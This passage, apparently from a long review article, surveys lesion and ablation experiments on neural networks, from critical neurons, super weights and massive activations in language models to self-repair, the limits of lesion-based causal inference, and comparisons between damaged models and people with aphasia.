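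Sager's group changed the training rule, so its result is compatible with the correlation that Morcos and colleagues found among more conventionally trained networks. But the result does mean that tolerance to deletion is unreliable evidence of generalisation in comparisons between networks trained under different rules.

### Critical neurons and single weights

Qin and colleagues, who reported the four-neuron collapse described earlier, found critical sets of 3 to 45 neurons in all 21 language models they studied. In Qwen2.5-72B, silencing three of more than 1.1 billion neurons raised perplexity from 10.2 to about 22,400. The model then scored zero on seven tests, including programming, mathematics and factual questions.

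The paper's summary reports a rise of 20 orders of magnitude for a model of this size, but its detailed results give that figure for the much smaller Gemma-7B. Any tenfold rise in perplexity also counted as a collapse in the search. Silencing 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B raised perplexity only from 7.4 to 101, which is serious damage but far less than in the 72-billion-weight model.

The damage was often abrupt. In a 70-billion-weight model asked for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one critical neuron silenced, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with all three.

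A deletion can be smaller still, because each neuron has thousands of weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight could raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce test accuracy to the level of guessing. They call such weights super weights. According to Apple's summary of the research, *The Super Weight*, removing thousands of other unusually large weights from Llama-7B, one of the models studied, did only marginal harm, even though some were larger than the super weight.

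In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights that Yu's group had identified in five models. The accuracy figures are the percentage of four-choice science questions answered correctly, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
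| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 | 47,951 | 60.6 | 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 | 42,024 | 73.3 | 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 | 3,543 | 81.9 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 | infinite | 80.3 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 | infinite | 80.8 | 25.1 |

OLMo-1B's perplexity rose 3,663-fold. OLMo-7B's rose even more steeply, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice test stayed well above chance. Neither score alone shows the full damage, because the test compares only the four answers on offer, and a model can choose correctly after its probabilities have become useless for writing text. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.00006 while each wrong answer's falls to 0.00002, the model still picks the right answer. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a company blog post, describes a similar result in a Qwen3 model, which wrote nonsense but still beat chance on multiple-choice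 questions.

### How a tiny deletion spreads

Many of these collapses involve massive activations, a handful of values thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found at most four among about 40,000 activations in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B. The largest was around 2,600, while the median activation was 0.2. The massive activations appeared at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly changed from one text to another.

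A super weight can produce one of these values, which residual connections then carry from layer to layer. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, in several models, one or two early blocks create the extreme values, the middle layers pass them on, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

In between, the extreme values affect everything else at the same token through normalisation, the step that rescales a token's activations before each block. For a list h of d activations, a common version is

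normalised h = √d × h / ‖h‖,

where ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares. Suppose a token has only four activations, 2,000, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Normalisation turns them into approximately 2, 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0001, so the next block receives almost the same input whatever the three small values are. If an experimenter sets the first activation to zero, the result is 0, 1.07, 1.60 and 0.53. The small values are now more than 5,000 times larger than the next block normally receives.

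The disturbance then reaches other tokens through attention. In the intact model, later tokens attend heavily to the tokens with massive activations and receive nearly the same contribution from them every time. This contribution works like a bias, the constant that sets a threshold in the lamp. Deleting the extreme values removes that constant, which later layers have learned to depend on.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing zeroing with mean replacement.

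| Change to Llama-2-7B | Perplexity | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing the four massive activations made the model collapse, while zeroing four ordinary ones had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages worked as well as keeping the original values, so they carry almost no information about the particular text. The model collapses because it depends on a constant value, and the collapse is not evidence that its knowledge of language is stored in those four activations.

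The critical neurons found by Qin's group may also supply a constant, which would explain why the same neurons were critical for every text longer than about ten tokens. The group argues that these neurons do more than produce unusually large values, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. This result rules out rounding errors, but the effect of a large constant would also survive a change of precision. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages would test more directly whether they supply a constant.

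This kind of dependence is sometimes avoidable. When Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with extra parameters to hold the constants, massive activations did not form. Some design changes in the 2026 study also suppressed them without making the model worse at predicting text.

### Collapse in two stages

Models that combine vision and language can begin to fail well before their perplexity rises sharply. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) silenced neurons in two such models while the models described photographs. The researchers tracked perplexity and scored how well each description matched its photograph, treating scores below 22 as no better than chance.

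In LLaVA-1.5, silencing the first four neurons lowered the matching score on pictures of cars from about 31 to 21, while perplexity barely changed. Lu and colleagues treat this as a first stage, in which the model's expression deteriorates but most of its comprehension remains. Silencing a fifth neuron raised perplexity from about 2 to more than 8,000, and the model produced no description. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

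The boundary between the stages depends partly on which measure is used. The model had already failed by the matching score when its perplexity was still normal. Stable perplexity is also limited evidence of comprehension, since perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

By contrast, when the parts that process images were damaged, the models still produced fluent text, but their descriptions no longer matched the pictures. In LLaVA-1.5, this required silencing at least 17 per cent of the neurons in the vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into activations. The second model, InstructBLIP, was much easier to disrupt. Silencing 30 to 150 neurons in the module that connects vision to language made its descriptions unreliable.

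InstructBLIP's language part appeared far sturdier. It collapsed only after losing 1,000 or more neurons, compared with four or five in LLaVA-1.5. However, Lu and colleagues ranked the neurons differently in the two models and say their method may not find the smallest critical set, so InstructBLIP could have a smaller one that their ranking missed.

### Models that seem to have no critical weights

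Subramanian and colleagues also chose weights by size alone in five other models. Zeroing the two largest candidates in each had no measurable effect on perplexity or accuracy. They conclude that the super-weight phenomenon is not universal. But other researchers have made some of the same models collapse, so the experiment is better evidence that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

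Qin's group disabled Llama-3.2-3B by silencing four neurons. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a different criterion to select about 1,500 of the model's weights, or 0.5 in every million. Zeroing them reduced the model's scores on most tests almost to nothing, while zeroing the same number of its largest weights did far less harm.

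Some models seem sturdier. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of zeros and averages in a wide range of models. The table gives some of the models' perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
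| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Substituting averages preserved performance in all five models, but only some of the models depended heavily on the constant, and Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which. Adding explicit parameters for the constants had prevented massive activations in GPT-2, but they found that it failed to do so in some cases.

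Architecture may account for part of the variation. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Wesel looked for super weights in four such models, and only the Qwen3 model stopped writing coherent text when he zeroed the candidates. He suggests that training the other three to share work evenly among experts kept any one weight from becoming indispensable, but he did not test this. An earlier conference paper, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, identified a very small number of critical experts in open models of this type.

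### Average-case and worst-case damage

Findings of redundancy and findings of extreme fragility concern different measures of damage. Let D(S) be the damage from deleting a set S of neurons. Random deletion experiments estimate the average-case damage, which is the mean of D(S) over all sets of k neurons, while searches for critical neurons look for the worst-case damage, which is the largest value of D(S) over the same sets.

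Random trials are very unlikely to come across a small critical set. If a network has n neurons and fails only when c particular ones are all missing, the chance that a random deletion of k neurons includes them all is approximately (k/n)ᶜ. For the three critical neurons in Qwen2.5-72B and a random deletion of 1,000, this is

(1,000 / 1.1 billion)³ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁹,

or less than one in a billion billion. Even deleting a tenth of all the neurons at random would hit all three only once in a thousand trials. A gently sloping curve from random deletions is therefore compatible with a sudden collapse after the loss of three chosen neurons.

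The worst case is also hard to establish. A network with 1.1 billion neurons has about 2 × 10²⁶ possible sets of three, far too many to test. A search that finds a critical set proves that the model is at least that fragile, but such a set may exist even if the search misses it.

The image studies mostly measured the average damage from deletions. Morcos and colleagues also deleted neurons one at a time, which gives some evidence about the most damage that deleting a single neuron can do in their networks. Those tests give little evidence about deleting combinations, since neurons that seem unimportant alone can be critical together, as in Llama 3.2 1B.

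The gap between random and chosen deletions also appears with larger components, such as attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that silencing five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by about 41 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for five random heads. Silencing the selected heads had almost no effect on general language tests, so the loss was selective rather than general.

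A language model can therefore spread information about its input over many neurons and still depend on a constant value that very few neurons produce. Random deletions mostly test how widely the model spreads the information, while a targeted deletion can remove the constant and disable the model while leaving most of that information intact.

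## What a lesion can and cannot prove

Researchers usually argue from a lesion to a function in three steps.

1. They removed one part of the network and changed nothing else.
2. The network then failed at a task.
3. Therefore, the part normally does the work that the task requires.

The conclusion can be false even when the failure is real. Zeroing the massive activations in Llama-2-7B disabled the model, although they supply little more than a constant. Researchers also use the argument in reverse, concluding that a part plays no role if removing it does no harm. Both versions rely on the first step, which is harder to get right than it seems.

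### Whether the information is gone

When researchers silence a neuron, the information it held may survive elsewhere in the same layer. To find where a layer encodes some quantity, they often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the quantity from the layer's activations. They then delete the combination of activations that the probe uses and see whether the model's performance falls. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe after each deletion, and the new probe was as accurate as the original in every case tested.

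Suppose two neurons both encode a number q, and the probe reads it from the first. Silencing that neuron disables the probe, but a new probe and the model's later layers can still read q from the second. So the model may still be using q if its performance is unchanged, and a drop in performance cannot be explained by the loss of q, because q is still there.

Jiang then made the deletion more thorough by repeatedly training a probe and removing the directions it used. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. Task performance turned out to depend mostly on representations that had seemed irrelevant. This method removes only information that a linear probe can detect, so information encoded in a more complicated way could remain.

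### Self-repair

A complete removal can also look harmless because later components respond to it. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Residual connections add the components' outputs together, so the right answer's logit is approximately a sum of contributions. Suppose one attention head contributes 2 units. If nothing else changed, removing it would lower the logit by 2. If the logit falls by only 0.8, then

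self-repair = 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.

The weights stay the same and the model learns nothing. Later components produce different outputs because they receive different inputs.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an early example in GPT-2 small. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When they silenced these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, copied the name instead.

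*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-weight model completing factual statements. When one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Some later layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Wang's group had suspected that dropout teaches models to compensate, but this model was trained without dropout.

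In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several models while the models processed ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms, neither of which requires a backup component. In one, later neurons partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1 to the logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, their net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

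The other mechanism is normalisation, which divides the activations by their overall size. Suppose one head contributes 2 to a logit of 10 and the other components contribute 8. If removing the head shrinks the overall size by 5 per cent, the remaining 8 becomes 8 / 0.95, or about 8.4, so the logit falls by about 1.6 instead of 2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

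### Standing opposition and dormant backups

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating parts were already opposing the removed part before the lesion. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, a core of one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict.

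Instead of deleting the core, the researchers changed its activation in steps. They measured the dose with a number λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has the activation from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the verdict followed a straight line,

E(λ) = c + γλ,

where c and γ are constants for that component. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. If c is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, it contributes −1 in the intact model, 0.5 at the halfway point and 2 when the core's signal is reversed. An experimenter who saw only the intact and lesioned models might conclude that the component had switched on in response to the damage. The intermediate doses show a response proportional to the change.

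Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two new doses, with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. The evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and the researchers selected components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different elsewhere.

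Their scale also shows why ordinary deletions can be hard to interpret. If a is the core's normal activation, m is the halfway value and v is the value the experimenter substitutes, then

λ = (v − m) / (a − m).

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false partner. Setting it to zero gives λ = (0 − 4) / (5 − 4) = −4, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. Setting it to its overall average, say 4, gives λ = 0, as intended. But for another pair with activations of 4.6 and 4.4, setting it to 4 gives λ = −5. Replacing an activation with its overall average can therefore remove the signal for one input and strongly reverse it for another, which may explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw.

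In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from the idea of a dormant backup, a part that does nothing until another part fails. Removing GPT-2 small's three name-mover heads lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. To find the heads that compensate, they remove each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect of removing them grows. The values below are illustrative.

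| Head | Effect in the intact model | Effect without the name movers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head that always matters | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Single lesions cannot distinguish a dormant backup head from an irrelevant one. With the joint method, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When the group instead removed other sets of three heads that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and effect on the output, the figure fell to 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The backups therefore emerged in response to losing the name movers in particular.

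The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their different terms suggest. A component with c = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the core's signal is gone. It would look dormant in Gong's test while following the line that Ahmad's group describes. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit and found that seven followed the line, all of them counterweights. Their account does not yet explain the other three.

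In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of compensation contributes in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. On the same name task, they silenced the ten heads that contributed most to the right answer, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits.

| Source of repair | Logits restored |
|---|---|
| Less suppression from heads that normally oppose the answer | 0.32 |
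| Net change in all other heads and layers | 0.51 |
| Normalisation and rounding | 0.14 |

The suppressing heads subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact model, so most of their suppression disappeared. That part of the repair fits the counterweight account well. The 0.51 is a net total over many components and could include both counterweights and true backups.

The amount of repair also depends on the model's size. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family after lesions that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-weight model restored about 0.55 logits and ended up slightly better than before, while the 12-billion-weight model restored only about 0.12. Anyone who measured only the final damage would conclude that these heads matter in the large model but not in the small one, although both lost the same direct contribution.

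A lesion can understate a part's importance even without self-repair. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) compares deletion with patching, which copies a part's activation from one input to another. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the sum of two parts' outputs is positive and "no" otherwise. Each part gives 2 for input A and −1 for input B, so the sum for B is −2 and the answer is "no". Copying either part's value from A to B makes the sum 1 and changes the answer to "yes". Deleting either part for B makes the sum −1, so the answer stays "no" even though patching shows that each part can change it.

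### Damage caused by the method of deletion

Lesions can also exaggerate a part's importance. Deleting a part may produce a combination of activations that no input could produce, and training does not prepare a network for such a state. Rushing and Nanda zeroed one head in Pythia-160M's last attention layer and found that the correct answer's logit sometimes rose, even where the head had been raising it. No later attention or neuron layer could have compensated, so the rise came from normalisation.

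Replacing an activation with a typical value reduces the problem, but the experimenter has to decide which inputs count as typical. In their study of name copying, Wang and colleagues averaged each head's activation over sentences with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar and removed the information about which name appeared twice. An average over the original sentences would have kept some of that information, because they all repeat a name.

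An activation from a single matched input is more realistic than an average, but it can still conflict with the rest of the network's activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes an alternative, optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest loss. This avoids attributing damage to the loss of a part when a better constant would have prevented it.

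Even a realistic replacement might do harm only because the network is fragile at that point. A size-matched control tests for this by making an equally large change there, but one unrelated to what the part computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) applies this control to an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image's patches in sequence.

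One experiment replaced a block's output with its average, then repeated the test with the same changes shuffled among the block's output values. For example, if the output is (3, 1, 2) and the average is (1, 1, 1), the real lesion changes the values by (−2, 0, −1). A shuffled version changes them by (0, −1, −2), which has the same overall size but gives (3, 0, 0).

In the smallest MambaVision model, a real lesion to one block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled changes did almost the same damage, and the 90 per cent interval for the average difference ran from −0.044 to 0.016 points. In two classifiers that use only attention, some real lesions did clearly more harm than the shuffled changes, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T. The control can therefore detect the loss of what a block computed.

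MambaVision's difference was near zero partly because each single lesion did little harm. Relative to the total damage, the effect of losing a block's content was about as large in MambaVision as in Swin-T, though much smaller than in DeiT-Small.

Removing all the blocks of one type also lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Shuffled changes to the same groups compounded much less. The single lesions had missed information that the blocks carried jointly.

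### Lesions that cancel each other

Some parts appear important only because another part is present. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a small network that plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. They lesioned every neuron and every connection separately, then tested many combinations.

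Silencing neuron 0 made almost no difference. But cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though silencing the neuron removes that connection too.

This happens because neuron 0 selects "no action". One of the network's inputs excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that self-connection, neuron 0 becomes too active, and the player stands still and gets shot. Cutting the exciting input as well restores normal play, as does silencing the whole neuron. Neuroscientists call it a paradoxical lesion effect when a second lesion reverses the effects of a first.

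Fakhar and Hilgetag accounted for such combinations with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. If the parts are added back to a fully lesioned network one at a time, each addition may change the score. A part's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. The researchers estimated it from 1,000 random orders. A simplified example with invented scores shows how it works.

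| Connections present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Exciting input only | 2 |
| Self-connection only | 10 |
| Both | 10 |

The self-connection changes nothing if added first and raises the score by 8 if added after the exciting input, so its Shapley value is 4. The exciting input lowers the score by 8 if added first and changes nothing if added second, so its value is −4. The real network's values had the same signs. Single lesions had not revealed the exciting input's effect because removing it alone does no harm.

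By Shapley value, neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the network, yet removing it alone from the intact network did not make play noticeably worse. The Shapley value averages over many heavily damaged networks, so it does not measure whether the intact network needs the neuron. It also does not show what the neuron does, which Fakhar and Hilgetag learned by following the activity of individual neurons during play.

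### Double dissociation

A damaged network may fail one task and pass another simply because the first is harder. If damage leaves a network with 70 per cent of its capacity, a task that needs 80 per cent will fail and one that needs 50 per cent will survive, even if both use the same parts. In a double dissociation, one lesion makes the network fail the first task but not the second, while a lesion elsewhere does the reverse. Difficulty alone cannot explain this, because it would make the same task more fragile in both cases.

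*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result of this kind in Qwen2.5-32B. For each of several groups of tasks, researchers selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons that contributed most and replaced their activations with averages. Doing this to the neurons selected for one group lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on that group and by 0.6 points on the other tasks. Doing it to neurons selected for other groups lowered accuracy on the first group by only 0.3 points.

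Even a perfect double dissociation does not prove that each task has its own module. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, and removed one transistor at a time to see whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing certain other transistors stopped only one game.

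The chip's design is well known, and no part of it is devoted to any one game. Its transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and disabling one can stop a single game if only that game needs the operation to start. The usual reasoning would wrongly label it a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip performed a single operation repeatedly, because a failure would then point to that operation.

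The opposite mistake is to conclude that two functions share machinery because lesions to single neurons never separate them. Suppose one task needs a number a and another needs b, and two neurons hold a + b and a − b. Silencing either neuron disrupts both tasks, since recovering either number requires both neurons. But subtracting a from both neurons leaves b and −b, which disrupts the first task and preserves the second, so the functions are separate.

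Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such combinations in networks that had learned 11 simple cognitive tasks. They compared a task that requires responding in the opposite direction from a stimulus with one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They scored how selectively the lesions impaired performance on each task, with 0 meaning no double dissociation. The two types of network differ in the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation.

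| What the lesion removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Combinations at right angles to each other | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Combinations at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the tasks looked inseparable until the researchers lesioned combinations of neurons. Saha and colleagues report similar separations in vision and language models, such as between grammar and meaning. This evidence is weaker because they mainly tested whether each set of combinations grouped similar images or sentences together, without measuring which abilities a lesion destroyed.

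### When a lesion supports a causal claim

An experimenter can run an artificial network on the same input with and without a lesion, keeping everything else the same. If the output changes, the lesion caused the change. Showing what the lesioned part normally does requires further evidence.

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The task depends on what this part computes | Realistic replacement values also cause the failure, and shuffled changes of the same size do less harm |
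| The part matters for this task in particular | Other tasks survive the lesion, and a lesion elsewhere has the reverse effect |
| The task can do without this part | Performance also survives when the experimenter removes likely backups or holds them at their normal outputs |
| The task can do without this information | New probes can no longer find the information, and performance survives |

To say what a part does, researchers also need to examine it while it is operating. Wang and colleagues found that the name movers in GPT-2 small direct an average of 59 per cent of their attention to the right name. They also tested whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the name was among the five tokens ranked highest by the head's output, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

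After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the heads that their method had identified as backups at their normal outputs, which stopped them from compensating. The right name's lead then fell sharply. With the backups free to respond, removing all three name movers had reduced that lead by only 11 per cent.

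## Damaged language models compared with people who have aphasia

People with brain damage provide an outside standard for interpreting lesions in a network. If a damaged network and a group of patients make the same errors on the same test, they may depend on similar processes, but the errors may also match for a simpler reason, such as some words being harder for everyone. At least six studies in 2026 compared damaged language models with people who have aphasia and reached conflicting conclusions.

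### Aphasia and the errors it causes

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. It can affect speech, comprehension, reading and writing, according to CBS News' *National Aphasia Awareness Month*. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with effort, leaving out much of the grammar, but understand others relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense, and often have trouble understanding others. People with anomic aphasia mainly have trouble finding words, and those with conduction aphasia mainly have trouble repeating them. Two people with the same diagnosis may still have quite different symptoms.

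Clinicians often ask patients to name pictures. The Philadelphia Naming Test has 175 pictures, and the examiner sorts each wrong answer by its relation to the right word.

| Error | Relation to the right word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Similar meaning | "dog" for "cat" |
| Formal | Real word with a similar sound | "mat" for "cat" |
| Mixed | Similar meaning and sound | "rat" for "cat" |
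| Unrelated | Real word with neither similarity | "table" for "butterfly" |
| Nonword | Made-up word with a similar sound | "sheeb" for "sheep" |
| Neologism | Made-up word with a different sound | "blick" for "tractor" |
| No response | None | Silence, or "I don't know" |

A patient's error profile on a picture-naming test is the share of answers in each category, such as correct answers, semantic errors and nonwords. Two patients may each name half the pictures correctly, yet one makes mostly semantic errors and the other mostly nonwords, which suggests that different steps have failed. Researchers can give a damaged network the same pictures, score its answers in the same way and compare the profiles. For a stricter comparison, they can check whether the network and the patients also fail on the same pictures.

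### One site of damage, two kinds of error

Hinton and Shallice used this approach in 1991 to study deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. A patient may make semantic errors, such as reading "peach" as "apricot", and also visual errors, such as confusing "cat" and "cot". Hinton and Shallice trained a small network to turn the letters of 40 short words into their meanings, then damaged one set of connections at a time. Wherever they placed the damage, the network made visual errors, semantic errors and errors that were both. A patient who makes both kinds of error therefore may not have two separate injuries.

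A damaged network can misread "cat" as "cot" or "dog" because of the way it settles on a meaning. Its first part turns the letters into a rough meaning, and a second part pulls that towards the nearest meaning the network has learned. Suppose meanings lie on a line, with "dog" at 0, "cat" at 4 and "cot" at 10, so the boundaries between them are at 2 and 7. Because "cat" and "cot" share letters, the first part places them closer together than their meanings are, putting "cat" at 5. The second part then pulls 5 to 4. If damage moves the starting point up by more than 2, the network reads "cot". If damage moves it down by more than 3, the network reads "dog". A word such as "rat", which is close to "cat" in both spelling and meaning, is an especially likely mistake.

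Hinton and Shallice built their network to model reading, whereas the language models in the recent studies learned from general text and images. This removes one source of circularity. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* that earlier models of picture naming were designed with separate stages for meaning and sound. The errors those models made were therefore weak evidence that people have these two stages.

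### Predicting a brain lesion from a model's errors

A group led by Julius Fridriksson at the University of South Carolina tried to link a language model's errors to places in the brain. The journal *Patterns* published the study in November 2026, according to Europa Press's *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA*. The figures here come from the group's preprint, *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*.

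The group damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model with 13 billion weights that processes images and text. They added noise to one layer at a time, in proportion to each weight, and varied the layer, the share of the layer they disturbed and the strength of the noise. The model then named pictures and completed sentences from a standard clinical test, the Western Aphasia Battery. The patients came from a database of 410 people with long-term aphasia after a stroke, but only 214 had suitable data for the naming analysis and 184 for sentence completion.

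The comparison had four steps.

1. For each of 24 brain regions involved in language, the group fitted a formula that predicts from a patient's error profile how much of the region the stroke destroyed.
2. They put the damaged model's error profile into the formulas, which gave a predicted brain lesion.
3. They found the five patients whose error profiles were closest to the model's and averaged those patients' real lesions.
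4. They measured the correlation between the predicted lesion and this average, and compared it with the correlation for five patients chosen at random.

| | Picture naming | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in damage that the formula explained, best region | 26% | 21% |
| Noise settings compared | 1,987 | 2,228 |
| Settings where similar patients matched better than random ones | 67.1% | 68.3% |
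| Median gain in correlation | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| Mean gain in correlation | 0.013 | 0.071 |
| p-value | below 10⁻²³ | below 10⁻⁶¹ |

These effects are modest. By chance alone, the comparison would favour the similar patients about half the time, and choosing patients by their errors raised the correlation by less than 0.1, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The p-values are tiny because the group tested about 2,000 settings on each task and counted each one as separate evidence. But all the settings come from one model, and neighbouring settings are likely to produce similar errors. Testing more settings would shrink the p-values further, even with no more patients or models in the study.

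The group also compared the 200 settings with the most semantic errors and the 200 with the most sound-based errors. Predicted damage for the semantic settings was relatively greater in the ventral stream, a set of brain regions associated with meaning, while for the sound-based settings it was relatively greater in the dorsal stream, which is associated with speech sounds. The balance of predicted damage between the two streams differed by 2.7 percentage points for naming and 5.6 for sentence completion. These differences are large relative to the variation within each group of settings, at 1.4 and 3.4 standard deviations, partly because the comparison leaves out the settings between the extremes. The group acknowledges that the pattern may come from the patient data used to build the formulas, in which semantic errors already accompany ventral damage.

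Fridriksson and one co-author own stakes in companies that hold patents on the method, and Fridriksson and Roger Newman-Norlund are inventors on another patent application. Fridriksson is also chief executive of one of the companies, ALLT.AI. In its press release, *ALLT.AI Publishes First-Ever Study Using Brain Lesion Data* (2026), the company cites the p-values and the full database of 410 patients, and says that "the AI failed like a human brain". Fridriksson made a narrower claim to Europa Press, describing a correspondence between patterns of failure, not between actual structures.

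### Whether any damaged system would match

Some researchers take matching errors as evidence that language models and brains divide language processing among their parts in similar ways. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that damaged models can help scientists study how distinct language functions break down. Others argue that many systems trained on language would make similar errors when damaged, that classifiers may label merely broken text as aphasic, and that models work with tokens, not speech sounds. Roll and colleagues concluded from their lesion experiments that the symptoms of aphasia depend heavily on how the human brain is organised, and do not follow from disrupting language processing in just any system.

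The brain-lesion test cannot settle the matter, because both lesions in the comparison depend only on the error profile. Suppose the formula for one region is

damage = 0.1 + 0.5 × (share of semantic errors).

If 40 per cent of a model's answers are semantic errors, the predicted damage is 0.3. A list of invented answers with the same error profile would also give 0.3 and lead to the same five patients. The group had already used those patients to fit the formulas, so the result mainly confirms that patients with similar errors tend to have similar lesions. An experimenter would need to compare the language model with invented error profiles to find out whether it adds anything.

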